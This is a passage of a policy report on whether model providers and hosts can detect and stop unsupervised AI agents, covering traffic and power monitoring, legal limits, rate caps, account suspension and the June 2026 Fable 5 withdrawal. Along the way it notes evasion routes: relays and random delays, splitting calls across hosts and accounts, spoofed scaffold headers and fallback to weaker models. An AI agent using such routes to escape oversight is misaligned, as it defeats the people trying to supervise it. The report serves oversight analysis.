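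A host would have a much harder job than the researchers did. Pouryousef and colleagues used small open-weight models on their own equipment, assumed that the observer knew where each exchange began and ended, and limited the classifier to a fixed list of answers. Zhang and colleagues observed traffic between a person and a hosted agent, whereas a scaffold host carries traffic between the scaffold and the model. Neither study tried to distinguish supervised agents from unsupervised ones.

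Even a small error rate would also produce many false positives across a host's customers. Suppose that 1,000 of a host's 100,000 servers run unsupervised agents, and that a test classifies both groups correctly 95% of the time. It would flag 950 of the agents but also 4,950 other servers, so about five in six flagged servers would not be breaking the rule. To find out which ones, the host would have to ask the customers or look inside their servers.

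### On a home computer

When the operator runs the scaffold at home, there is no scaffold host, so no company has a rental record for the machine or can inspect it. The operator's internet provider carries the same encrypted packets and could note connections to a model API, but they would be mixed with the household's other traffic, including any ordinary chatbot use.

A detector like the one Canale and Soulis built would need the operator's cooperation. It works on company laptops because the employer manages them, and even there it misses agents inside virtual machines. Canale and Soulis say a determined user with administrator rights can defeat it, and most people have those rights on their own computers. If the model also runs at home, nobody outside can even see the calls to it.

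### What chips, power and network traffic reveal

A GPU host has much better information from the start because its customers rent expensive, specialised machines. Some customers use them for graphics or scientific computing, but Heim and colleagues think hosts can usually tell these jobs from AI work, and can probably tell large-scale training from large-scale inference.

Training keeps many chips steadily busy, with heavy traffic between servers and little to the outside. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes thousands of chips running at or near full power for days or months. Inference load varies with demand, and a model that serves agents elsewhere must keep exchanging data with them. An earlier study summarised in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) found that training left about 3% of the available power unused at its peaks, compared with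 about 21% for inference.

Researchers have developed these methods mainly to find hidden training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a data centre with one dominant training run and compares it with the same data centre running inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings from the chips. Its dataset includes 93 training workloads, 59 of which the researchers disguised as inference or as work unrelated to AI. In both studies, inference is the innocent explanation. A customer who runs a model for unsupervised agents has no reason to disguise it, because the host expects to see inference.

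The host can infer little from its measurements about the purpose of that inference. An agent's calls have long prompts and short answers, and chips draw power differently when processing a prompt than when generating an answer. A server that mostly processes prompts might therefore be serving agents, but it might equally be summarising documents for a law firm. The power and network data would not show whether a person approves the tool calls.

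### Large deployments and small ones

Chip-hours are a good measure of scale. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips working for 90 days. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used 10^26 operations as a reporting threshold. Very few customers rent that many chips, so a host could investigate each customer.

A customer who runs an open-weight model for a few dozen agents might rent one eight-chip server, and a smaller model would need less hardware. The training run above would need 7,500 times as many chips as that server. Other customers rent the same kind of server to adapt a model to their own data, run a company chatbot or generate images. A fleet of many thousands of agents would stand out, because the number of chips limits how many copies of a model can run and how fast they can answer. But a rule aimed at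 such fleets would not cover a single agent working without supervision for a month.

Inference is also easier than training to divide between hosts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that one actor could evade a limit by running workloads that seem to belong to many different customers.

 
That 2025 report also cautions that the numerical precision of a customer's calculations, another possible clue, does not reliably separate training from inference.

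Inference may also become more scattered. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes a possible future in which inference moves from a few large sites to thousands of small ones close to users. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) rates inference as easier to move than training, but notes that it has to stay near users to answer quickly. Speed matters less for an unattended agent because nobody is waiting for its reply, so its operator can choose a distant host.

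### Heim et al. and the argument from training

Heim and colleagues make the fullest case for using hosts as regulatory intermediaries, much as governments use banks against money laundering. They give compute providers four roles:

- *Securers* protect models and data from theft.
- *Record keepers* retain information about customers and their use of chips, so that investigators can trace an incident to someone.
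- *Verifiers* check who the customers are and whether their workloads match what they have declared.
- *Enforcers* limit or cut off customers who break the rules.

They judged record keeping highly feasible because hosts already hold the data for billing and maintenance. For verification, they cited classifiers that told apart AI workloads of ten model designs with 95% accuracy. They added that researchers building such classifiers mostly ran the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error leads to a report to a regulator. Hosts could not check finer details, such as which model a customer was running, without seeing the customer's code or data.

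The paper covers both training and deployment but focuses on the most advanced models and the largest users of chips, so a company that rents out $4 servers is largely outside its scope. Several of its arguments also depend on features of training that agents lack.

Hiding a training run costs more than hiding an agent. A customer can disguise a training run by using the chips less efficiently, but on a run that costs tens of millions of dollars, the waste may be too expensive. An agent on a rented server needs no disguise, and adding a relay or random delays costs almost nothing.

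An agent's work is also much easier to split among providers than a training run. Heim and colleagues argue that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computing power as the last. If the reporting threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would have to spread the next training run over more than ten providers to stay below it, and the parts would have to work together. An agent's model calls are separate requests, so its operator can send each one to a different host as long as the scaffold keeps the history.

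A hosting provider cannot tell how closely anyone supervises an agent from the computing power it uses, although computing power does roughly indicate what a newly trained model may be able to do. Heim and colleagues suggest that future thresholds for deployed systems could consider their ability to act with limited direct supervision, but a host could not tell from any of the measurements they list whether a system had crossed such a threshold.

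Record keeping carries over best. If an agent attacks a website from a rented server, the website has the server's address, and the host can look up who was renting it at the time. This works even for the cheapest server, and even if the host had not recognised the agent beforehand. But it helps only if the customer gave a real identity, which is why rules on identifying cloud customers matter, and only after someone has noticed the harm.

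### Legal and privacy objections

Heim and colleagues answer privacy concerns partly by pointing out that their proposal affects a few large companies, and that privacy laws protect companies less than individuals. This defence would not cover a search for agents, because the host would have to examine nearly all its customers, including hobbyists and small shops, to find the few running agents. Chan and colleagues had the same worry about monitoring by compute providers.

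Lu examines how far the US Constitution would let the government require such monitoring. Her article is about training AI models, but much of the reasoning depends on the kind of data rather than on what the customer is computing.

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government and by private companies acting as its agents. Courts have allowed a law that makes online services report child abuse images they know about, partly because it does not order them to search for them. By the same reasoning, Lu thinks a host would probably not become a government agent by reporting what it already knows, but might if the law compelled it to inspect customers' data. A duty to report known unsupervised AI agents would therefore be legally safer than a duty to look for them, but a scaffold host would seldom know of any.

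Legal protection also depends on the kind of data. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. Lu expects this to cover usage logs and the amount of computing a customer buys, just as courts have applied it to network addresses. She expects encrypted content to remain protected, because customers who encrypt it are actively trying to keep it private. Her second prediction is less settled, since the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption does not create a right to privacy, and courts disagree about whether customers give up protection when they accept a company's terms of service.

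The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts usually accept a duty to disclose plain facts, such as how many chips a customer used. Lu expects courts to be stricter about a duty to judge whether a model could serve malicious purposes, because that is partly a matter of opinion. A duty to judge whether an agent is "fully autonomous" could face the same objection unless the law defined the term by something the host can measure.

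Her strongest objection is to forcing a host to build tools that decrypt its customers' data. She argues that this would be compelled speech, because the host would have to write code that contradicts its public promises about privacy. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock an attacker's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone by other means, so the court never fully resolved the question. Some scholars reply that code that only performs a function is not protected speech.

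Lu recommends limiting reports to objective usage figures and accepts that regulators would learn less. The loss of information would be severe for autonomy restrictions, because the figures a host can report with little legal risk do not show whether anyone supervises the agent. The scaffold's code and logs might show this, but they have the best claim to protection.

### Confidential computing

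Cloud companies commonly encrypt data in storage and in transit, but a processor ordinarily has to work on readable data. Confidential computing protects data during processing too. The processor runs the customer's program in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that the host's software and staff cannot read. Microsoft, Amazon and Google offer versions of this. Lu reports that Amazon's staff can maintain such machines only through a restricted set of commands that give no access to customer data. Some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, have the same feature, so confidential computing can protect a model as well as a scaffold.

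With this, a scaffold host no longer just promises not to look. It cannot read the prompts, the scaffold's code or the key for the model API, even if a court orders it to hand them over. The host still knows who pays, and because it has to deliver packets, it can record their size, timing and destination. This weak evidence might make it suspicious of a server, but it can no longer check by looking inside. A GPU host likewise keeps its billing records and can still measure a server's power use from outside, but it cannot inspect the model or its prompts.

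The same hardware can also help an honest customer prove something to a host or regulator without revealing the underlying data. Heim and colleagues discuss proofs that a developer ran a particular safety test or did not train on a particular dataset, and note that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use when they wrote. An agent's operator might similarly prove that a server is running an approved scaffold that waits for confirmation before every payment. The proof would not show whether a person or another program gave the confirmation. An operator who wanted to avoid the confirmation requirement could rent an ordinary server and offer no proof, so the method would work only if hosts or model providers refused to serve agents without proof.

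## What can each of them do to limit or stop a loop?

A model provider can refuse an agent's calls, and a host can stop the machine the agent runs on. Refusing calls stops the agent from making further decisions, but programs it has already started keep running. If the online shop's agent has scheduled a batch of emails for midnight, the server will send them even if Anthropic closes the account at eleven. Suspending the server would stop both the agent and the emails, but the operator could start the agent on another server the next morning with the same model. Both companies can also take milder measures, and the provider has more of them.

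### Training a model to pause and ask

A developer can train its model to ask a question when instructions are unclear or an action would be hard to undo. The question stops the run until someone answers it. Whether the agent asks can depend on the details of the case. The shop's agent might pay a $30 refund for a broken cup but ask first if the customer has claimed five broken cups in a month.

Training a model to stop and ask is a slow way to limit loops, because a change in behaviour usually has to wait for a new version of the model. Only the developer can do it, not a cloud company or router that resells the model. It mainly inconveniences operators who leave an agent running overnight and find in the morning that it stopped to ask a question. They can resume the run by answering. But operators also write the model's instructions, so they can tell it not to ask, or they can let another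 program answer. Training therefore sets a useful default but does little to restrain an operator who wants the agent to run alone.

### Blocking requests with classifiers

Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers while the main model is working. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company uses them to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Classifiers act within a single exchange, and Anthropic can improve them without retraining the main model. After researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic took about two weeks to train a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

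The classifiers also block many harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately sets them to stop some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The new classifier also flagged routine coding and debugging more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users also complained that basic biology questions were blocked.

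Blocking a request does not necessarily stop the loop. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notified the user and sent the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. An agent could continue with the weaker model for that step without its operator doing anything. A provider could treat long unattended runs the same way, or return an error if it wanted them to stop. However, supervised and unsupervised agents send nearly identical requests, so a classifier cautious enough to catch most unsupervised agents would also catch many supervised ones.

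Providers can also weaken a model's answers without telling the user. Anthropic did this to limit the use of Fable 5 for AI research, and Goldman (2026) reported that the company dropped the policy a day after the model's release. Operators are less likely to work around a limit they don't know about, but those affected by mistake also won't know to complain.

### Caps on rate and spending

Providers already count requests and tokens for billing, so they can cap either one immediately and with little counting error. But neither number measures autonomy. The shop's agent makes one call every 7.2 minutes, so a limit of one request per minute would allow it 1,440 calls a day, about seven times as many as it needs. Such a limit would slow a fast coding agent or a large fleet but would not affect a single agent that works slowly for a month.

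A daily limit has a similar problem. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) says that a person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can make thousands of requests. The shop's agent, with 200 calls, falls within the human range.

How soon a spending cap stops an agent depends heavily on the model and on how well the operator uses caching. With a cap of $500 a month, the shop's agent would stop on the sixth day if it used Fable 5.2 without caching. With caching it would run for 19 days, and on Haiku 5.5 it would never reach the cap. A cap would also stop a closely supervised agent that was doing expensive work. Operators can resume by waiting for the next period or, if the provider allows it, by paying more. Waiting could be costly for a shop that reaches its cap in the week before Christmas.

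A per-account cap limits an agent's total activity only if something also limits the number of accounts the operator uses. Sessions are even easier to multiply, because many scaffolds routinely start new ones. A limit of 50 calls per session would not affect an agent that opens a new session for every email and keeps its long-term notes in a file on the server.

Operators often divide work across accounts without meaning to avoid a rule. For example, a company may give each department its own account. A provider could apply one cap to all of a verified customer's accounts, but the cap would not cover the customer's use of other companies' models. Where many people share one account, a cap can be too strict, because a few heavy users can exhaust the allowance for everyone.

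### Requiring confirmation from a person

A provider's ability to enforce confirmation depends on who carries out the action. In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic hosts the session and could hold back a tool call until the customer approves it. When the operator's scaffold runs the tools, the provider can only withhold the model's next answer.

The model API provider could, for example, stop answering after every 50 calls until the account holder confirmed on the provider's website that the agent should continue. That confirmation would be harder to fake than a user message in the conversation. The shop's owner would have to confirm four times a day. If a confirmation was due at 1 a.m. and the owner gave it at 8 a.m., the agent would miss about 58 calls.

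Resuming takes one click, but a click does not show that the owner looked at what the agent had done. A compulsory click might interrupt people like the experienced Claude Code users, who approve actions automatically but still watch the agent, while careless operators could click without reading.

### Vetted access: Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Mythos could answer requests that a classifier would block on Fable, because Anthropic had checked the customer beforehand.

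A provider could divide access to autonomy in the same way. The general version of a model might stop after a certain number of unattended calls, while approved customers could use a version without that limit. The provider would then not have to guess from traffic whether an operator was trustworthy. It would still have to recognise long unattended runs by everyone else, so vetting does not replace the other measures.

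Vetting is slow for applicants, but a provider can withdraw access quickly. It screens organisations precisely, but is much less precise about what their employees do after approval. Small firms and independent researchers are the most likely to be refused by mistake because they have fewer credentials to show. Those refused can apply again or use the general version.

Customers can add a check of their own. GitHub (2026) kept Fable 5 off for business customers of Copilot, its coding assistant, until an administrator enabled it. Enabling it meant accepting Anthropic's 30-day data retention, but a similar setting could make a named person in each company responsible for allowing unattended runs.

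### Suspending an account

Once a provider rejects an account's key, the next call fails, so the shop's agent would normally stop making decisions within 7.2 minutes. Everything else on the account would stop too, including any chatbot on the shop's website.

Automated systems can suspend the wrong users. VentureBeat reported that in January 2026 Anthropic's abuse filters banned some users by mistake during a crackdown on unauthorised scaffolds, and that the company reversed the bans. Restricting a reseller affects many more people. Windsurf, a coding product, said in June 2025 that Anthropic had given it less than a week's notice before cutting nearly all its direct capacity for the Claude 3.x models. Windsurf removed direct access for free users and let customers supply their own Anthropic keys. Paid users got direct access back some weeks later.

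Anthropic can sometimes cut off a single customer of a reseller. In January 2026, employees of the rival developer xAI lost access to Claude inside the code editor Cursor. xAI co-founder Tony Wu wrote in a memo that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against its major competitors. Cutting off a single customer requires the reseller to know who the customer is and to cooperate.

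To resume, a suspended operator can appeal or switch to another provider's model. It may also still have access to the same model through a cloud company or router, because those companies have their own customers and do not necessarily apply Anthropic's suspensions.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

Withdrawing a model affects every operator who uses it. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing them, because the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (2026) that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees.

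The government acted after learning of the Amazon researchers' findings about Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic objected that less capable models could find the same software flaws. The dispute was a full-scale test of control at the model API, although it was not about agent autonomy.

Access to Fable 5 ended within hours of the US government's order to suspend it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that called the model about once a minute. It succeeded at 9:57 p.m. and failed at 9:59, a little over four and a half hours after the order. The error message included an instruction to switch to Opus 4.8.

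But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including US citizens whom the order allowed to continue. An order to immediately stop serving unsupervised agents would create much the same problem. The provider would have to guess which customers the order covered or suspend supervised agents as well.

The withdrawal also reached customers of other companies. GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot the same day, and Anthropic later had to restore the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Anthropic's other models remained available everywhere, so dependent users had an obvious substitute. How smoothly they changed over depended on their software:

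- At GitLab, which sells tools for software development, agent chats that used Fable 5 kept producing errors until engineers removed the model from the service. GitLab's incident report *2026-06-13* (2026) says that users had to select another model by hand.
- Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* told the software company's customers that any agents rerouted automatically to Opus 4.8 would remain there after Fable 5 returned, unless someone switched them back.
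- Developers who had been evaluating Fable 5 returned to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or earlier Opus models, according to The Next Web, which called the loss significant for work that involved a lot of coding.

Some agents therefore stopped until a person intervened, while others could continue on a weaker model without intervention. The withdrawal made those agents less capable but no less independent. It was also a fairly gentle test, because few businesses can have come to depend on a three-day-old model.

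Security teams had more to lose, because some had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives asked the administration to lift the ban. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US cybersecurity official, warned that such a blunt restriction could push people towards less transparent workarounds.

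No operator could bring the models back by changing a setting or paying more. Anthropic spent the next two weeks negotiating with the government and building the new classifier. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on Fable 5. Anthropic restored that model to users worldwide the next day, and the cloud companies did so soon after. Mythos customers had lost access in the initial shutdown despite being vetted, but the vetting meant the government had a list of known organisations and could approve some before others.

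### Third-party scaffolds on subscription plans

Anthropic sells Claude through its metered API and flat-rate monthly subscriptions. According to its Claude Code terms, the usage limits on individual plans are based on ordinary use by one person. Agents can use far more, and in 2026 Anthropic repeatedly changed the rules for subscribers who ran agents in other companies' scaffolds.

The first restriction came in January, when Anthropic began blocking requests whose headers falsely identified them as coming from Claude Code, its own scaffold. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had been sending such requests and letting people sign in with their Claude subscriptions. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said unauthorised scaffolds caused bugs and unusual traffic that the company could not properly diagnose. Many developers suspected the real reason was cost. One estimated that a month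 of Claude Code use could easily cost more than $1,000 at API prices, while Anthropic's Max subscription cost $200.

In early April Anthropic stopped letting Claude subscriptions cover use through OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and similar tools. This time it gave capacity as the reason. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, as saying that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had by then joined Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying his software's features and then shutting out open-source competitors.

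In both cases Anthropic restricted a way of paying. A subscriber could still run the same loop with the same model by using an API key, and from April also by buying extra usage. The main obstacle was the price, with increases of up to 50 times for some users, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI instead worked with OpenCode to let people use their Codex subscriptions there.

The January block shows how hard it is to identify a scaffold from its requests. OpenCode sent headers that identified it as Claude Code. Anthropic only had to tell its own software's requests apart from all others, yet it still banned some users by mistake. On the ordinary API, customers may write any scaffold they like, so there is no single legitimate pattern to compare requests with.

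Identifying the scaffold would not show whether anyone supervised the agent, either. Ralph Wiggum, a popular plugin for Claude Code, kept returning failed results to the model until the code passed its tests, while someone using an outside scaffold might approve every command.

In May Anthropic announced a rule that came closer to targeting autonomous use. Subscriptions would work with outside scaffolds again, but that use would count against a separate monthly credit. The credit would also cover automated jobs on GitHub and Claude Code's non-interactive mode, which a script can start with nobody at the keyboard. According to VentureBeat, the credit would be $20 on the Pro plan and $100 on one of the Max plans. Once it ran out, automated use would stop unless the subscriber had agreed to pay API prices for further use. At current API prices, $100 would run the shop's agent on Fable 5.2 for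 just over a day without caching and for nearly four days with it.

Anthropic paused this plan on 15 June, before it took effect. *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* said then that third-party apps still drew on ordinary subscription limits, and an update in October said the same of Claude Code's non-interactive mode. The separate credit would have capped spending on unattended use, but Anthropic would have needed its own software or the outside scaffold to identify that use accurately.

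### What a host can do

A host's levers act on the machine or the network connection. They need no knowledge of what the model is doing, so they work even if the host has never seen a prompt:

| Lever | Speed once the host decides | Precision | Who suffers from a mistake | What the operator must do to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling processor or network speed | Seconds | One server, but every program on it | Visitors to a website on the same server | Wait, pay for more capacity or move |
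| Cutting network access | Seconds to minutes | One server, or certain addresses it contacts | Anyone who uses the server's other services | Persuade the host to remove the block, or move |
| Suspending the machine | Usually seconds to minutes | Everything on one server | The same people, and anyone waiting for a running job | Get the host to restart it, or start a copy elsewhere |
| Closing the account | Minutes, or longer if the host gives notice | All the customer's servers | The customer's whole business | Appeal, or open an account with another host |
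| Preserving a copy of the disk | Minutes to hours, depending on its size | One server's stored data | People whose private data are on the disk | Nothing, because copying need not stop the server |

Throttling hardly affects an agent whose model runs elsewhere. A scaffold can run on a slow processor, and at one megabit per second each request from the shop's agent takes only 1.6 seconds to send. To stop the agent from sending its daily 40 megabytes, the host would have to cut the connection to less than about 4 kilobits per second, which would make the shop's website unusable.

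Blocking only the model's addresses would leave the website online. This works for Anthropic's reserved addresses, but if a model service shares its addresses with unrelated websites, the block would cut them off too. The block stops only the connection to the model, so any programs the agent has already started keep running.

Suspending the server stops those programs as well, but it may interrupt them halfway through an action. If the agent has sent a refund request but not yet recorded the reply, it might refund the customer twice after a restart. The host cannot tell from outside when it is safe to stop. Suspension also does not recall emails already sent or end jobs the agent has started on other machines.

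The host should copy the disk before deleting anything. The copy can help investigators because it may contain the scaffold's code, its notes and a record of approvals that the model provider never receives. It may also contain the shop's customer emails. If the operator has encrypted the disk with a key the host does not hold, the host cannot read any of it.

A GPU host can take the same steps, but suspending its machine stops the model and every agent that depends on it. The operator can load the same weights onto chips rented from another company, but that takes longer and costs far more than replacing a $4 server, especially if suitable chips are scarce.

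### What it takes to restart the shop's agent

If the host suspends the shop's server, the owner can copy the scaffold from a backup to another small server and start it again. The backup holds the program, its instructions, its notes and the key for the model API. The move might take an hour and cost a few dollars, and the agent would be as capable as before. Without a backup, the owner would have to set up the program again and would lose the agent's memory. Closing an account without letting the customer retrieve any files is therefore much more severe than suspending one machine.

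If Anthropic withdraws the model, a copy of the scaffold won't help, and the owner has to choose another model. Switching may mean changing only one line in the settings, but the new model may interpret the same instructions differently, so the owner should test how it handles refunds before trusting it with money. A replacement from another company also cannot use the encrypted reasoning that Claude produced earlier.

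Losing access to a model hurts an agent most when its task needs the best model available, and less when another closed model or an open-weight one is good enough. A weaker substitute may be adequate for an agent that answers email, and moving from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 would lower the bill from $790 to $420 a month with caching. But an engineering project that takes several days may fail on the weaker model.

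Suspending only the shop's account with Anthropic would be easier to get around. If the owner could buy Fable 5.2 through a cloud company or router, they would only have to open an account there and change the key for the agent to resume with the same model and scaffold. To prevent this, Anthropic would need its resellers to recognise the customer and refuse service too.

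## What share of agent activity would a rule at each point reach?

Developers of closed models receive roughly 90% or more of what businesses spend on language models. Their share of tokens ranges from 30% to 80%, depending on whose traffic is counted. There is no comparable estimate for hosting companies, because an agent's server is too cheap to show up in cloud spending figures. Published market shares measure money, tokens, requests or customers, not agents. They can still indicate how many companies a rule would have to cover and how easily an operator could find one outside it.

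### Shares of enterprise spending

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveys American businesses every year about the models they use. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that Anthropic received 40% of enterprise spending on language models, OpenAI 27%, Google 21%, and smaller developers the other 12%. Menlo asked about 500 decision-makers what share of their AI workloads used each model, weighted the answers by business size, and checked the result against published accounts.

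The market has become more concentrated since then. By September 2026, Anthropic's share had risen to 55% and OpenAI's to 31%, while Google's had fallen to 9%, according to a Chinese newspaper's account of Menlo's next report (Yue, 2026, *Global enterprise AI spending reaches $176.8 billion*).

Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) ranks Anthropic first. Menlo invests in Anthropic, and the report's web page carries a message congratulating its "partners" there on going public. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at very large companies and ranked OpenAI first, with about 56% of those companies' spending on models (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). The two reports appeared within two months of each other.

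Besides bias, the surveys' methods could explain why their results differ. Andreessen Horowitz left out AI coding start-ups, which buy a great deal of model access, whereas Menlo included start-ups and gave more weight to the bigger ones. Both surveys found that a few developers of closed models receive most of the spending, which is the most important finding for a rule. In Menlo's 2026 figures, open-weight models received only 4% of American enterprises' spending on models.

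These shares also group spending by the model's developer, which is not always the company that runs the model. Menlo asked businesses which models they used, so a business that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock presumably adds to Anthropic's 55%, even though AWS runs the model there. A rule that applied only to Anthropic's own service would reach less than 55% of this spending.

### Shares of tokens on a router

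*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Over the year to November 2025, closed models from outside China processed 70% of the tokens on average, Chinese open-weight models 13%, and other open-weight models nearly 14%.

By June 2026 the proportions had reversed. The investor Tunguz found that open-weight models processed 69% of the OpenRouter tokens he could classify, and closed models 31%.

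News reports usually describe this change as a contest between China and the United States. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026) says that OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026. Of the nine busiest models, six were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, while three were American and processed 19 trillion. Models outside the top nine processed the other 80 trillion, so the total Chinese share could be between 53% and 91%.

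American developers' traffic grew even as their share fell. In the same week of 2025, the whole router handled 7.2 trillion tokens, well under half of what those three American models processed a year later.

A developer's nationality is also a poor guide to which government could enforce a rule. For example, an operator can buy access to the Chinese model Kimi from DigitalOcean, which has to obey American law. OpenRouter records which company ran each request, but its public rankings group traffic by developer.

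The order changes again when OpenRouter ranks developers by number of requests. In the week beginning 19 October 2026, DeepSeek had 26.5% of requests, Google almost certainly 20.1%, OpenAI 18.5% and Anthropic 5.5%. Giveaways can change the token rankings quickly. Two of the ten busiest models in late October were free versions, and one of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, had grown more than tenfold in a week.

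Routers attract developers who want to compare models, move work to whichever is cheapest, or keep a second model ready in case the first fails. A bank that has signed a contract with one model developer has little need for a router. Yicai Global points out that OpenRouter's figures exclude model developers' own APIs, the cloud platforms, models that companies run on their own machines, and consumer apps. Aubakirova and colleagues add that more than half of OpenRouter's use came from outside the United States.

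OpenRouter is therefore a poor sample of the whole market, but it may better represent the operators who could most easily avoid a rule, because they can already switch models by editing a name in their settings.

### Why the measures disagree

Differences in customers explain part of the gap between spending and tokens, but price produces a large gap even among the same customers. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports both measures for its gateway, another router. In July, Anthropic had 65% of the spending and 30% of the tokens, while the four largest open-weight developers had less than 9% of the spending and 36% of the tokens. Fortune (2026) reported a similar split on OpenRouter, where Anthropic had roughly half of the spending and about 12% of the tokens.

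Customers tend to pay for expensive models when the work is difficult. Chen (2026) reported in *China's large language models extend their lead in API use* that writing software was the largest category of spending on OpenRouter. Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of that spending, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10%.

The share of activity that a rule on closed models would cover therefore depends on both the customers and the unit:

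| Traffic | Date | Closed models' share of tokens | Closed models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| American enterprises, from Menlo's survey | September 2026 | 81% | 96% |
| Vercel's gateway | July 2026 | At most 64% | At most 91% |
| OpenRouter | June 2026 | 31% | No figure |

The Vercel figures are upper limits because the company counts only four open-weight developers and leaves out smaller ones. Menlo's two percentages are consistent with the average prices Yue reports, which are 13 cents per million tokens for open-weight models and 70 cents for closed ones. At those prices, open-weight models with 19% of the tokens should account for about 4% of the spending.

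### Counting agents

Spending is a bad way to count agents. Without caching, the online shop's email agent costs $2,640 a month on Fable 5.2 and $33 on Haiku 5.5. One shop using Fable would therefore count as much as 80 shops using Haiku, even though each agent would answer the same amount of email.

Ranking by tokens removes the effect of price but adds another distortion. If a scaffold split the 100-turn loop described earlier into two 50-turn sessions, it would send 3.45 million tokens instead of 5.95 million. The agent would make just as many decisions, but the ranking would show 42% less activity.

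Requests that end in a tool call approximate agent work more closely. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026) found that they made up 22% of requests in April 2026, up from 11% six months earlier. They accounted for 59% of all tokens, or about five times as many tokens per request as other requests. According to Yue, Menlo's 2026 report attributes 80% of OpenRouter's tokens to agents.

Based on these figures, agents almost certainly produce most of the traffic on both services now. The figures do not show how many agents there are, because a few large fleets of coding agents could account for most of the tokens, and an ordinary chatbot that looks up a delivery date also makes a tool call.

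Surveys of companies come closer to counting agents, and they give yet another ranking. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) describes a survey in which 162 businesses named their main platform for building agents. Of these, 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic, so Anthropic came third despite receiving the most enterprise spending. But the survey counts a business with one agent the same as a business with ten thousand, and it leaves out hobbyists.

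These measures also don't separate supervised agents from unsupervised ones. Anthropic tried to do so in a study of its own API traffic, but the study covered only one developer and counted tool calls.

### Shares of the cloud market

Figures for cloud companies are more consistent, but they are even further from a count of agents. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives estimates from Synergy Research Group, which tracks enterprise spending on cloud infrastructure. That spending reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier:

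| Company | Share of spending |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% |
| Microsoft | 19% |
| Google | 16% |
| Alibaba, Oracle | 4% each |
| SpaceX, which owns the model developer xAI | 3% |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave, Salesforce | 2% each |
| Twelve others, including OpenAI, IBM and Tencent | About 1% each |

The first three have 61% of the market between them, but that does not mean they host 61% of agents. Suppose ten million agents each ran on a separate server that cost $4 a month. Their operators would spend $120 million a quarter on hosting, or 0.07% of the market. All ten million could move from Amazon to a small German company without changing any of the percentages in the table.

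Synergy does not name Hetzner or DigitalOcean, which specialise in cheap servers, although either would be an obvious choice for running a small scaffold. Its figures exclude laptops and home computers.

Cloud spending is a somewhat better guide to GPU hosts, because their customers spend far more. CoreWeave, one such host, mainly rents out AI chips. But Synergy's total also covers storage, databases and other services, and the market shares do not separate customers who run agents on rented chips from those who train models on them.

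### Concentration

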